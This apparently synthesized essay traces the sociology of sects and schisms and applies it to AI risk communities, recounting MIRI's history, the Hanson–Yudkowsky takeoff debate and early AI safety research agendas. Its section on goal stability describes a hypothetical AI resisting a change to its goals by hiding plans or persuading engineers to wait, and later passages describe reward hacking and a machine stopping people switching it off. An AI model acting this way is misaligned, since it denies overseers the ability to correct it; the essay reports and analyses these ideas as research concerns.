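# How ideological schisms in AI risk communities shape their research agendas

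## How sociologists explain sects and schisms

People who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) fall into several communities, which disagree about which dangers are real and whether anyone should build more advanced systems. The AI safety community worries mainly that people could lose control of increasingly capable AI, or misuse it, with catastrophic results. The worst case is an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many of the community's members and much of its money came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The AI ethics community worries mainly about systems already in use, and focuses on bias, injustice, the treatment of workers and who is accountable for harm. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI faster and governments to restrict it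 little. Their best-known movement is effective accelerationism, or e/acc.

Commentators often describe the quarrels among these communities in religious terms such as sect, schism and cult. Sociologists gave those words technical meanings long ago, and a few have counted schisms and looked for their causes. Their findings matter for research agendas (the problems a community thinks are worth studying and the methods it thinks suit them) because after a split, both those who stay and those who leave have colleagues who agree with them more than before. They then choose their next problems among those colleagues.

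### From church and sect to tension

The German sociologist Max Weber was the first to use "church" and "sect" as sociological concepts. In *Church-Sect Theory*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, William Swatos stresses that Weber meant them as ideal types, simplified constructs that help a researcher compare real organisations. Weber distinguished the two by how people join, which is normally by birth for a church and by decision for a sect. His associate Ernst Troeltsch, a theologian, instead held that a church compromises with the secular order and a sect refuses to. His distinction was richer but harder to apply, because anyone can find out how a member joined, while what counts as a compromise depends a good deal on who is judging.

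H. Richard Niebuhr, an American theologian, brought the distinction between church and sect to English-speaking readers in *The Social Sources of Denominationalism* (1929). He treated the two as ends of a scale and described how groups move along it. A sect begins in protest, grows, accommodates itself to the wider society, and in time looks much like the church it left. Its most demanding members then have the same complaint its founders had, and this accommodation leads to what the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society calls "yet another round of sectarian schism".

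Later writers added more types. Howard Becker had four and J. Milton Yinger six, and others subdivided the sects. In 1963 the sociologist Benton Johnson reduced these to a single variable, whether a group accepts its social environment, as a church does, or rejects it, as a sect does. In *Church and Sect Revisited*, Johnson (1971) admitted that sociologists still could not agree on a definition, though most thought it should include a group's attitude to its surroundings.

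Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge, two American sociologists, called Johnson's variable "tension" and set about measuring it. They divided it into three components, which their book *The Future of Religion* (1985) sets out:

- Difference: members believe and behave otherwise than the surrounding society does.
- Antagonism: the group and the society each reject the other's standards.
- Separation: members keep mostly to each other's company.

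The components of tension can vary independently. A group may hold very odd beliefs while its members marry, work and argue with outsiders every day, and it would probably behave differently from a group that lives in a compound. *Sectarian Tension* (Bainbridge and Stark, 1980) used existing data to check whether tension was too vague to measure. Several indicators ranked American Christian denominations in about the order that intuition would suggest. This result supports using tension as a measure but does not show what tension causes.

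The same two authors drew the distinction between a sect and a cult that many sociologists of religion now use. *Doing Field Studies of Religious Movements* (Pitchford, Bader and Stark, 2001) restates it. Both are deviant organisations, meaning that they do not support the norms around them. A sect keeps traditional beliefs and practices, and forms when the losers of an argument inside a church leave. A cult has beliefs that are too novel for the society in which it appears, because somebody either invented them there or imported them. The label therefore depends on the place. The Hare Krishna movement is a sect in India and a cult in France, and Catholicism is a cult wherever missionaries first bring it to a non-Christian country. For the study of schisms, the important difference is that a sect has a parent body, whose members, property and founding texts it can claim, while a cult starts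 without one.

Niebuhr described how groups drift towards lower tension, and Pitchford and colleagues offer a mechanism. As a movement ages, some members acquire money, education and good jobs. These members also tend to have the most control over the movement, and they want its doctrine to permit what they can now afford, such as an expensive house. So they relax the rules, and members who were attracted by the old rules may form the next sect. A group that depends on rich patrons may likewise have to compromise to keep the donations coming.

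Growth also loosens a group. Among *n* members there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a congregation of 50 has 1,225 and one of 400 has 79,800, too many for everyone to know everyone. Pitchford and colleagues cite an older survey of churchgoers in northern California. In that survey, about half of those in congregations of under 50 had four or five of their five closest friends in the same congregation, compared with 15 per cent in congregations of over 400. Members of the large congregations hear more doubt from their friends, and their commitment tends to be weaker.

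### Why costly demands can strengthen a group

If tension is uncomfortable, it is puzzling that strict groups survive. The economist Laurence Iannaccone gave the best-known answer in *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), which models religion as a club good with positive returns to participation, meaning that each member gets more out of the group the more the others put in. A service with a full, singing congregation is worth more to everyone present than a half-empty one. Such a group has a free-rider problem, because a person can enjoy the singing and the help in hard times while contributing little, which lowers the value of the group for everyone else.

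A rule that looks pointless can solve this free-rider problem, even if no member is irrational or deceived. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a half-hearted member gains 2 units of benefit from turning up and doing little, while a devoted member gains 10. The group then adopts a conspicuous style of dress that reduces everyone's benefit by 3. The half-hearted member is now better off staying at home, but the devoted member still gains 7. Once the free riders have left and average effort has risen, the devoted member's 10 may become 14, which leaves 11 after the reduction, more than before the rule. Strange dress or a ban on outside pursuits also makes life elsewhere less attractive to those who remain, and they put the time they save into the group.

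Iannaccone meant the model to cover political parties, communes and work groups as well as churches. Econlib's *Religious Fundamentalism and the Art of Motorcycle Club Maintenance* applies it to universities, where the most prestigious departments often look down on outside consulting. On this account, the norm screens out less zealous scholars and keeps the rest focused on academic work. The same might happen in a research community that expects newcomers to read a long canon, accept low pay or give up a promising job elsewhere.

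The economist Michael McBride thinks this account overlooks that a free rider today may be a committed member in ten years, if people contribute more the longer they are exposed to a religion. In *Why Churches Need Free-riders*, McBride (2014) therefore treats free riders as a risky but necessary investment. Strict churches screen out the riskiest free riders but still accept some, and only ultra-strict churches turn away everyone except their members' children. No single level of strictness is best, because a group that raises its demands gains commitment now but may have fewer recruits later.

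### What sets off a schism

A schism divides one organisation or movement into two when part of it leaves or is expelled. Doctrinal disagreement is common and rarely leads to schism, although the people involved in a schism nearly always say that doctrine is the reason. Nancy Ammerman, who studied the conservative takeover of the Southern Baptist Convention in the 1980s, wrote in Baptist Standard's *How denominations split* (2019) that her research had confirmed Niebuhr's claim that differences over theology or practice are seldom enough to split a denomination.

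The quantitative evidence comes mostly from two studies of American Protestants. Robert Liebman, John Sutton and Robert Wuthnow published the first in 1988, covering 1890 to 1980. They tested several organisational characteristics, and only the number of members stood out. *Denominational Schism* (Karacuka and Leroch, 2005) quotes their conclusion that it is the "most powerful single predictor of schism". Liebman and his co-authors guessed that large bodies have trouble policing their boundaries, which gives insurgents a chance to take resources and form their own group.

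Sutton and Chaves (2004), in *Explaining schism in American protestant denominations, 1890-1990*, extended the data. They assembled the life histories of 178 Baptist, Lutheran, Methodist and Presbyterian or Reformed denominations, which had 68 schisms between them over the century. Each year in the life of a denomination counts as one observation, 9,358 in all, and the statistical model estimates how the chance of a schism in a given year depends on the circumstances of that year. (This is what statisticians call an event-history design.)

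Their argument is that schisms arise from resistance to consolidation, that is, to attempts by a national leadership to centralise, to merge or to enforce a common policy. So they expected the risk to be high just after a founding or a merger and low just after a schism, when the quarrelling factions have already parted. The estimated yearly rates, with *t* as the number of years since the event, are:

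- after a founding or merger: *r* = exp(−6.180 − 0.451 ln *t*)
- after a schism: *r* = exp(−7.833 + 0.105 ln *t*)

At one year these give 0.0021 and 0.0004, a ratio of about five. The curves meet at about 20 years, roughly the time it takes for the generation that lived through the event to be replaced. The absolute rates are for a denomination of a thousand members outside the main liberal church federation, but the ratio is the same for any size.

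Larger denominations were again more prone to schism, and the final model's coefficients imply that a denomination with ten times as many members has a rate of schism about 2.7 times as high. Denominations in the liberal federation had a rate about 70 per cent lower than others of the same size, while membership of a conservative federation made no difference. Sutton and Chaves infer that a theological commitment to pluralism protects a denomination from schism. War, immigration, business failures, a recent wave of schisms elsewhere and the centralisation of church government had no detectable effect. However, the sample leaves out the most centralised churches, such as the Catholic and the Episcopal, so it was unlikely to reveal any effect of centralisation.

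Sixty-eight schisms are not many for a model with this many variables, so these results call for caution. When Sutton and Chaves estimated the effects of mergers and foundings separately, the estimate for mergers had the opposite sign from the one expected, but its margin of error was too wide for it to mean much. The statistics therefore provide little evidence about mergers alone. The reason for the size effect is also unclear. Large bodies may contain more kinds of people, or they may simply be harder to control. Karacuka and Leroch suggest that a group may also divide when trust becomes scarcer than information, since a large network gives its members more information but a small one gives them better signals about whom to trust.

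The historical cases in the paper are in some ways more persuasive than the coefficients. American Methodists disagreed about slavery from the founding of their church in 1784. In 1816 they adopted a rule that no slaveholder could hold church office if the law of his state allowed him to free his slaves. The compromise lasted until 1844, when the General Conference tried to remove a Georgia bishop who had become a slaveholder by inheritance and marriage. He was within the rule, because Georgia forbade him to free his slaves. In 1846 the southern delegates formed a separate church. The disagreement was sixty years old by then, but the attempt to enforce one answer to it was new.

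Those who leave rarely say that they have become something else. No group in the 68 cases changed its denominational family, and Methodists who left still called themselves Methodists. The social psychologists Fabio Sani and Steve Reicher made this the centre of their explanation. People who share an identity expect to be able to agree, and they usually try. But if some members think a proposal would change what the group fundamentally is, they cannot agree with its supporters, and each side can start to see the other as a different group. *Contested identities and schisms in groups* (Sani and Reicher, 2000) examines a video and a booklet that Forward in Faith, an organisation opposed to women priests in the Church of England, produced for a rally. The campaigners presented the ordination of women as a change in the Church's essence that broke with its doctrine and cut it off from other Christians.

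That explains the anger. In the same material, whether opponents should leave or fight on from inside depended on whether they expected a fair chance to press their view within the Church. Sani and Reicher therefore link schism to the perception of both a change of essence and a lack of voice. Their evidence is the rhetoric of one campaign, which does not record why individuals actually left. Still, their account fits the Methodist case well and describes how the dispute looked to the people in it, which the event-history studies could not measure.

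### Boundaries and movements in science

Researchers do not belong to their communities quite as worshippers belong to a church, and two ideas from the sociology of science help explain part of what theories of religious sects miss. The first is boundary work, Thomas Gieryn's 1983 term for researchers' efforts to define who belongs in their field and what counts as proper work there. One of his examples was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who changed his public defence of science to suit his opponent. Tyndall presented science as practical and tied to observation when he argued against the clergy, but as theoretical and pure when he argued against engineers. Both descriptions had some truth in them. So when one group of researchers calls another's work unscientific, speculative or merely political, it is worth asking both whether the charge is correct and what the speaker stands to gain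 or keep, such as authority, jobs or independence.

The second idea is Scott Frickel and Neil Gross's 2005 general theory of scientific and intellectual movements, which they defined as collective efforts to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. They expected such a movement to arise when high-status members of a field grow dissatisfied with its prevailing approach. In their theory, the movement succeeds if it can obtain jobs, money and prestige, has places where recruits meet and work together (graduate departments, conferences, laboratories), and can frame its ideas to address the field's existing concerns.

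Frickel and Gross's theory differs from the theory of sects on where leaders come from, and this can be checked. Pitchford and colleagues note that sect leaders usually come from the lower or younger clergy of the parent body, while Frickel and Gross would look for leaders near the top. Their theory also gives money and jobs a larger role than theology, so it naturally suits anyone who suspects that funders and employers, more than convictions, decide what a community studies.

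### Four questions to ask of a split

Pitchford and colleagues wanted researchers to collect the same facts about every religious movement, so that others could compare the cases. Two of the four questions below come from their list, and the other two come from Sani and Reicher.

1. Did the two sides share a parent body? If they did not, there was no schism in the strict sense, only two groups that grew up apart and later competed. The linguist Emily Bender makes this objection to talk of a schism between AI ethics and AI safety.
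2. Which side wanted more tension with the surrounding society? People who leave because the parent is too lax form a sect movement. People who leave because it is too strict form what Pitchford and colleagues call a church movement.
3. What identity did one side accuse the other of betraying?
4. Did the dissatisfied members have a voice, or at least think that they had?

The same questions apply to the Methodist split. The two sides plainly shared a parent. The southerners left to avoid tension with the slaveholding society around them, so theirs was a church movement. An abolitionist in Boston would still have seen them as the deviants, since tension is always with a particular society. On identity, they could complain that the Conference had broken the settlement under which they had belonged. They had a voice in the sense that they had delegates, but delegates who expect to be outvoted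 have little reason to stay.

The relevant date for the test is when someone tried to impose a policy, which may be decades after the first disagreement. The answers can also suggest that ideology was not the cause. Pitchford and colleagues also ask whether the leaders' ambition was the main motive, and a researcher may change employers for a better salary without joining a sect.

### Objections to the comparison

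Sociologists built this theory to describe Christian churches, mostly European and American ones. Even in that setting, the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society lists many criticisms of it, including that it is vague, describes without explaining, and does not apply outside its own time and place. Applying it to research communities is harder still, because scientists can belong to several at once, and many stay in one because an employer pays them to. It is also unclear which society an AI researcher is in tension with, since someone may fit in well in the technology industry and seem very strange to everybody else. The mechanisms are more general than the typology, which partly answers these objections. Iannaccone's model requires only a group whose members benefit from each other's effort, and Sutton and Chaves suspect that consolidation breeds dissent in any body that depends on voluntary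 commitment, such as a party, a union or a social movement. They had no data on such bodies, so their idea remains a hypothesis for AI researchers.

Both "cult" and "sect" have been used as insults. Pitchford and colleagues complain that the popular press calls almost any group outside the largest denominations a cult, and Swatos argues that the word never belonged in church-sect theory. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, the term "denomination" was introduced to counter the negative sense of "sect", and London's Presbyterians, Baptists and Congregationalists were already using it for themselves in 1702. "Sect" is still useful because it indicates that a group split from another. "Cult" adds little to "new movement" except hostility, so it is better avoided.

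The most important objection is that a belief may be correct even if someone holds it because their friends do, or because it resembles a story they heard as a child. Effective altruists have argued over this point. The writer who started one online exchange put worry about AI in a class of claims that have rarely come true, roughly that a god-like being is coming, perhaps soon, and that we will have heaven on earth if we prepare properly and perish if we do not.

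Another participant replied that the conclusion depended entirely on the choice of class. If the class is warnings of enormous change, it includes correct ones, such as a physicist saying in 1942 that atomic weapons are coming and an Aztec scout reporting strangers in giant boats in 1519. The first writer answered that the aim had been to point out the resemblance, not to talk anyone out of the belief. That seems to be about all the resemblance can support. It might reasonably lower a newcomer's initial estimate that the belief is true, but it cannot replace examining the arguments. The same goes for the social origins of AI ethics and of accelerationism.

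A third participant conceded more, writing that effective altruists do resemble religious fundamentalists in their readiness to take strange ideas seriously, but that better habits of checking protect them, such as inviting criticism and testing how well their confidence matches the results. That defence depends on how good the checking is. The sociology is relevant here because a group whose members mostly talk to one another will hear less criticism than it thinks.

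Another suggestion from the exchange was that the religious story may distort how people picture the danger, even if the danger is real. The story of a single superintelligent machine that arrives and turns on its makers is familiar and spreads easily. A slow, decentralised shift of economic power from people to machines is harder to tell as a story, so perhaps fewer people work on it than should.

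## Before 2014: worry about AI grows out of transhumanism

The AI safety community began among transhumanists who wanted superhuman machines as soon as possible. Transhumanists think technology can and should take people beyond their biological limits, including ageing and death. In the 1990s, many of them met on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group named after "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy. The Observer (1995) described the Extropians as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians, with Max More, a 30-year-old from Bristol, as its driving force.

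Maxwell Tabarrok's *A Double Feature on the Extropians* (2023) lists as members Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would become the best-known advocate of stopping AI development, along with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom). Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* adds Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. A quarter of a century later, e/acc revived much of the Extropians' optimism. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who criticise the whole tradition, group the people who fear AI with the people who want to hurry it under the name TESCREAL, in which the first E stands for extropianism, as Prospect explains. They seem to be about right that the two groups share origins, though members of the tradition already disagreed with each other in 1998.

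That year several of them debated "the Singularity", the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge's term for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which he thought the future unknowable. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), Bostrom replied that a superintelligence would keep whatever basic values its makers gave it. It might even fill the universe with park benches, but only if somebody made a serious mistake. Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because even a very clever machine would need money, experiments and the cooperation of others. He also saw Christian apocalyptic hopes in the idea, so the comparison with religion goes back at least to this debate and came from insiders. Yudkowsky, the most enthusiastic contributor, warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and not to humanity.

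### Yudkowsky changes his aim

At 17, Yudkowsky offered an interim meaning of life in *Sites* (1996), a post to the Extropian list: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Two years later, he recognized that the Singularity might kill people but decided that this did not matter much. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he wrote that superhuman minds would be ethical but might still take people apart for spare atoms, and he asked whether it was so horrible "if humanity dies giving birth to something greater".

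He reasoned that if moral questions have true answers, a more intelligent mind should be better at finding them and more inclined to act on them. Programmers could then only get in the way by imposing their own goals, which he called "a hideously bad idea" in the 1998 symposium. He also considered that morality might be a product of evolution with no truth behind it, and admitted that he could then be "suicidally wrong".

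Before AI safety was a field, Yudkowsky also saw the risk of human extinction as a reason to build AI faster. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) thought nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out the human race and AI was the best means of preventing that. He wanted to build a "seed AI", a program initially less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. The plan included a new programming language, an open-source AI industry, support from Silicon Valley millionaires and a readiness to oppose or evade regulation.

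In July 2000 Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In 2001 the institute published Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a design study nearly as long as a book. It used "Friendly AI" for systems that benefit people and do not harm them, even after improving themselves far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky now thought the programmers' choices mattered a great deal, but he still did not want anyone to slow down. The study's table of contents marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and selective support with a plus.

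Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that hoping to stop AI altogether was a mistake in weighing risks. People who find every existential risk equally unacceptable may prefer a 95 per cent chance of facing a 90 per cent risk to the certainty of facing a 20 per cent risk, because the first option leaves a 5 per cent chance of facing no risk. But its total risk is 85.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.9), more than four times that of the second.

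The larger change in Yudkowsky's views came around late 2002. By his account in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he was writing a story about a physical effect that forced events towards a particular outcome without thinking. He came to see this effect, human intelligence and natural selection as "optimization processes", because each pushes the future into a narrow range of possibilities. Such a process can steer towards anything, so intelligence alone gives no reason to expect good aims. When he looked again at his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run, and killed everyone in the process.

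In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky says the right response was to admit that he was not ready to write code. He recalls that if you admit this among people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities), "your status drops like a depleted uranium balloon".

Both essays are memoirs written about six years after the events. He warns that he is unsure of the order of events, and one commenter remembered the change as coming a year or so earlier. But records from the period support the general direction of the change. The institute cancelled its programming language in 2003, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its tax filings also show a gradual retreat from building AI. Until 2006 its stated purpose was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. From 2010 it was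 to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI. From 2013 it was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and building such an intelligence was listed last, and only "as necessary".

Yudkowsky's confidence changed less than his conclusion. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) collects evidence that he made a dramatic and apparently overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. That is a reason to give his later estimates less weight, but it doesn't affect whether the argument about optimization is sound, which anyone can check without trusting him.

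### Hanson and Yudkowsky argue about takeoff

If intelligence does not guarantee good aims, it matters how much warning people will get. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how fast takeoff would be on Overcoming Bias, a blog Hanson had started two years earlier. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

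The core of it fits into a small calculation, based on an argument that Hanson had already made in the 1998 symposium. Suppose an AI needs a week to make itself 1 per cent smarter, and suppose the next 1 per cent is equally hard. The smarter machine then needs only 1/1.01 of a week, and the one after that less again. The sum of all these times is finite:

1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 weeks

On these assumptions, intelligence would pass any limit within two years. But if each improvement is also 1 per cent harder than the last, every improvement takes a full week and intelligence grows at a steady 1 per cent a week. If difficulty rises faster, growth slows. The dispute is largely about how quickly improvements get harder.

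Hanson thought they ran out quickly. His evidence was that better computer tools had made engineers more productive for decades without speeding up progress in computer chips, because the engineers' tasks had also become harder. In 2008 he added evidence from the history of the world economy, whose growth had sped up enormously with farming and again with industry. A similar jump could cut the economy's doubling time from about fifteen years to a few weeks. He expected the gains from such an upheaval to spread across many firms, because firms copy and trade with one another.

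Yudkowsky replied that none of these histories included a mind rewriting the process that produced it. He pointed to human evolution, where natural selection worked on our ancestors much as it had on other apes, but a brain about three times the size of a chimpanzee's gave humans abilities far out of proportion to the difference in size. He therefore thought one project might pull far ahead of the rest of the world in months, or even hours.

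Much of the debate, in which neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky persuaded the other, was about what should count as evidence. Hanson gave most weight to theories that economists had already tested on ordinary cases. He asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that claims its tools improve one another so well that it will soon outgrow everyone else, and to consider what evidence an investor would want before believing it. Yudkowsky thought the choice of past cases decided the answer in advance, and that it was better to reason from causes.

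Their answers imply different research. If takeoff is gradual, people can watch early systems fail, repair them and make rules as they go, so working out the details decades ahead has little point. If it is sudden, the first attempt has to succeed, and researchers need the theory before anyone builds the machine. The Singularity Institute planned for a sudden takeoff.

### LessWrong trains and recruits

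Yudkowsky had wanted a book on rationality since at least 2003, when he told a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers". He evidently hoped the book would attract them. It became the Sequences, several hundred blog posts about probability, bias, science and AI, which he finished in April 2009. Two months earlier he had started LessWrong, a community blog, with his Overcoming Bias posts as its first material.

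In its account of its work in 2009, which Timelines quotes, the Singularity Institute (SIAI) called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and noted that many of its visiting fellows had discovered the institute there. In 2010 Yudkowsky also began publishing a serial Harry Potter story about a boy who reasons well, and several larger donors first learned of the institute through it.

Having to read hundreds of essays is a demanding entry requirement, much like those of Iannaccone's strict churches. Readers who finished them shared a vocabulary, but most of the people left to judge new arguments had also learned to reason from the same author.

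LessWrong users gained status through votes, called karma. In the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Legg objected that nobody could solve friendliness without a concrete AI design, and that a group which tried would not be the first to build an AI. His comment has 3 points, while Yudkowsky's reply, that friendliness is not a module but the whole AI, has 15. Two replies by another sceptic, Tim Tyler, have −17 and −12, low enough for the site to hide them, but one in which he agreed with Legg about the race has 1. This is only one thread, and readers may have voted years later, but it suggests that they rewarded agreement with Yudkowsky without punishing all dissent.

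Publishing on a blog was fast, and anyone could object in public. But most of the specialists who might have connected the ideas to earlier work, or rejected them, were not reading the blogs. Some of the ideas still reached universities. The 2009 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, discussed Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky.

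### Why an AI might resist a change to its goals

By 2013 the institute had settled on mathematics, and two of its three main topics were decision theory and logical uncertainty. Decision theory asks what a rational agent should choose, including when others can read its program and predict its choice. Logical uncertainty concerns facts that follow from what an agent knows but that it has not had time to work out, such as a distant digit of pi. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

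A hypothetical example illustrates the problem of goal stability. An AI's only goal is to cure malaria, and its engineers want to change that goal to curing cancer. The AI predicts that it will cure 900 cases of malaria if it keeps its goal, and 50 cases of malaria and 1,000 of cancer if the goal is changed. It compares these outcomes using its current goal, so only the malaria cures count, and 900 is better than 50. It therefore has a reason to prevent the change, perhaps by hiding its plans or persuading the engineers to wait, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike its makers.

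This holds for an agent that maximises one fixed measure of success and understands what the change would do. In a comment under *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Roko objected that human minds do not work this way and said he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become such agents. The objection is a good one, because the argument shows what one idealised kind of agent would do but leaves open whether anyone would build it.

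An agent may also want to keep its goal but be unable to ensure that it will. Suppose it acts only when it can prove that an action is good, and it wants to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule. To trust the successor, it must accept that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, is an obstacle because a consistent system that includes arithmetic can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. The agent could check every future action itself, but that would defeat the purpose of building a smarter successor. It could instead give the successor a weaker proof system, but the system would weaken again with each generation. MIRI's researchers spent much of 2013 on this obstacle.

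The institute's researchers mostly did not work on the machine learning of the day. In the autumn of 2012, a neural network from the University of Toronto won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. That November, the institute held its first Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection, and it held three more by September 2013. The choice to focus on logic follows from the belief in a sudden takeoff, because it would be unwise to stake the future on a system that nobody can prove anything about. Money may also have influenced the choice, since the institute was small and mathematicians need little equipment.

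### Karnofsky's critique

The closest thing to an outside review came from GiveWell, a charity evaluator co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who already had some connection to the community. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) says that its writer knew of the subject only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and the institute's president, and liked the community's analytical approach to doing good. In 2011 Karnofsky corresponded about the institute with Jaan Tallinn, one of its donors. Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, was on their first call.

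Karnofsky announced on LessWrong itself in May 2012 that GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He argued that an AI with supposedly friendly goals would still be extremely dangerous, since a small error in the theory could be fatal. He also argued that the institute had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. A route planner, for example, displays the best way home but doesn't drive anyone there, and he thought that advanced AI might work like this. He found that the institute had few accomplishments and little endorsement from experts. The institute had also reported the theft of about $119,000 in 2009.

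Yudkowsky answered that a tool able to make superhuman plans would need much of the same theory. Somebody would have to define what makes a plan good, and the user could not check a plan too complicated to understand. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, conceded much of the criticism of how it was run. Within a year the institute had sold its annual conference, changed its name and cut back on outreach. Muehlhauser had begun improving its management before the review, so it is unclear how much Karnofsky influenced these changes.

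The institute was more receptive to criticism of its management than of its agenda, and the agenda became more mathematical afterwards. According to Justen, Karnofsky later took the risk of an AI catastrophe much more seriously, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy, the foundation he co-founded, made that risk an official area for grants.

### Was it a schism?

The people involved certainly came out of the same transhumanist movement. The institute sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's conferences in 2004 and 2005, well after Yudkowsky had changed his aim. The change increased tension with AGI builders, who wanted to see code, but probably reduced it with everyone else, since most people want humanity to survive.

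The case for a schism is weak on identity and voice. Yudkowsky called his own earlier views foolish but did not accuse other transhumanists of betraying the cause. He and Hanson argued on the same blog, and one post in their debate, "We Agree: Get Froze", records that both favoured cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope of later revival. Karnofsky published his critique on a forum closely tied to the institute.

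Ben Goertzel came closest to leaving in protest. He was the institute's director of research and ran OpenCog, a project to build AGI, until the institute lost interest in it and he stepped down in 2010. That autumn he publicly rejected what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that AGI without a proof of safety would almost certainly end the human race, but no faction followed him.

This change of mind happened inside one movement. Legg had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that the people trying to build AI would get there first. In 2010 Yudkowsky nonetheless introduced him and Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, to Peter Thiel at a party after the institute's conference. Thiel was already funding the institute, and within weeks he was funding DeepMind too. People in the movement already disagreed about whether to build AI before knowing how to do it safely, but nobody could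 yet impose an answer on anyone else.

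## 2014 to 2019: AI safety and AI ethics form separately

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford professor who ran the Future of Humanity Institute, took the arguments from the blogs to an academic publisher with *Superintelligence* (2014). He repeated the familiar point that intelligence does not guarantee good aims, and he argued that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. A superintelligence whose only goal was to make paperclips might therefore kill everyone without any ill will. The book let readers learn the argument without reading several hundred blog posts, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it.

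According to Conn's *The AI Wars* (2015), few AI researchers worried about safety at the start of 2015, but that changed within a year. Conn was writing for the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, and she partly credits the institute's own conference for the change. But MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) also describes the conference as the turning point. About 80 people attended it in Puerto Rico in January 2015, according to Conn's *2015 a year in review* (2015).

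The Future of Life Institute seems to have planned its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) so as not to frighten anyone off. Only one of the five main sessions was about an intelligence explosion. The other four were a general overview and sessions on jobs, law and ethics, and the path to human-level AI. Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig and three founders of DeepMind sat on the organising committee. No MIRI staff did, although Yudkowsky spoke on a panel. There were no journalists, and nobody could repeat what a speaker had said without permission, so a sceptic could attend without seeming to endorse anything.

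A week later, over 70 people had signed an open letter asking for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), lists the president of the main American AI society among the signatories, along with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Frickel and Gross would expect such support from people near the top of the field to help an intellectual movement succeed. Outsiders were interested too, and GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* records that the organization had paused its inquiry into AI risk until it could attend the conference. Some hostility remained, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark felt they had to deny in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that their agenda was "anti-AI".

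### Old worries become machine-learning tasks

The conference made the subject respectable but gave machine-learning researchers little to work on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave them five problems, illustrated with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. All five concerned accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. The six authors came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and two of them, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had attended the conference in Puerto Rico. A month later, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) matched most of these problems with topics on its own agendas, sometimes only roughly.

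| Problem | What the robot might do | Nearest MIRI topic |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | Measuring and limiting a system's impact |
| Avoiding reward hacking | Cover up a mess so that it no longer sees one | Goals about the world instead of sensor readings |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a lost phone because people cannot check every decision | Helping overseers judge what a system did |
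| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | No direct match |
| Robustness to distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning methods in an office | Noticing when training data leave a case unclear |

Side effects are one example of this translation. The old worry was that a machine would ignore everything its makers forgot to mention. Amodei and colleagues treated this as a missing term in the reward, the score that a system learns to maximise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot earns 10 points for moving a box by a direct route that breaks a vase, and 9 points for taking a detour that avoids it. The robot will take the direct route. If the designer subtracts 2 points for every other object the robot changes, the direct route earns 8 points and the robot will take the detour.

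However, if somebody puts a cup of coffee on the table, this penalty counts the cup as a change to the room, and the robot can win back 2 points by removing it. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still, so that the cup wouldn't count against the robot. But standing still can also do harm, for instance if the robot is holding something heavy. Amodei and colleagues proposed starting with a toy room full of vases, rearranged each time, to see whether a robot could learn to avoid breakage in general. Unlike the arguments about superintelligence, this was something a graduate student could test by experiment.

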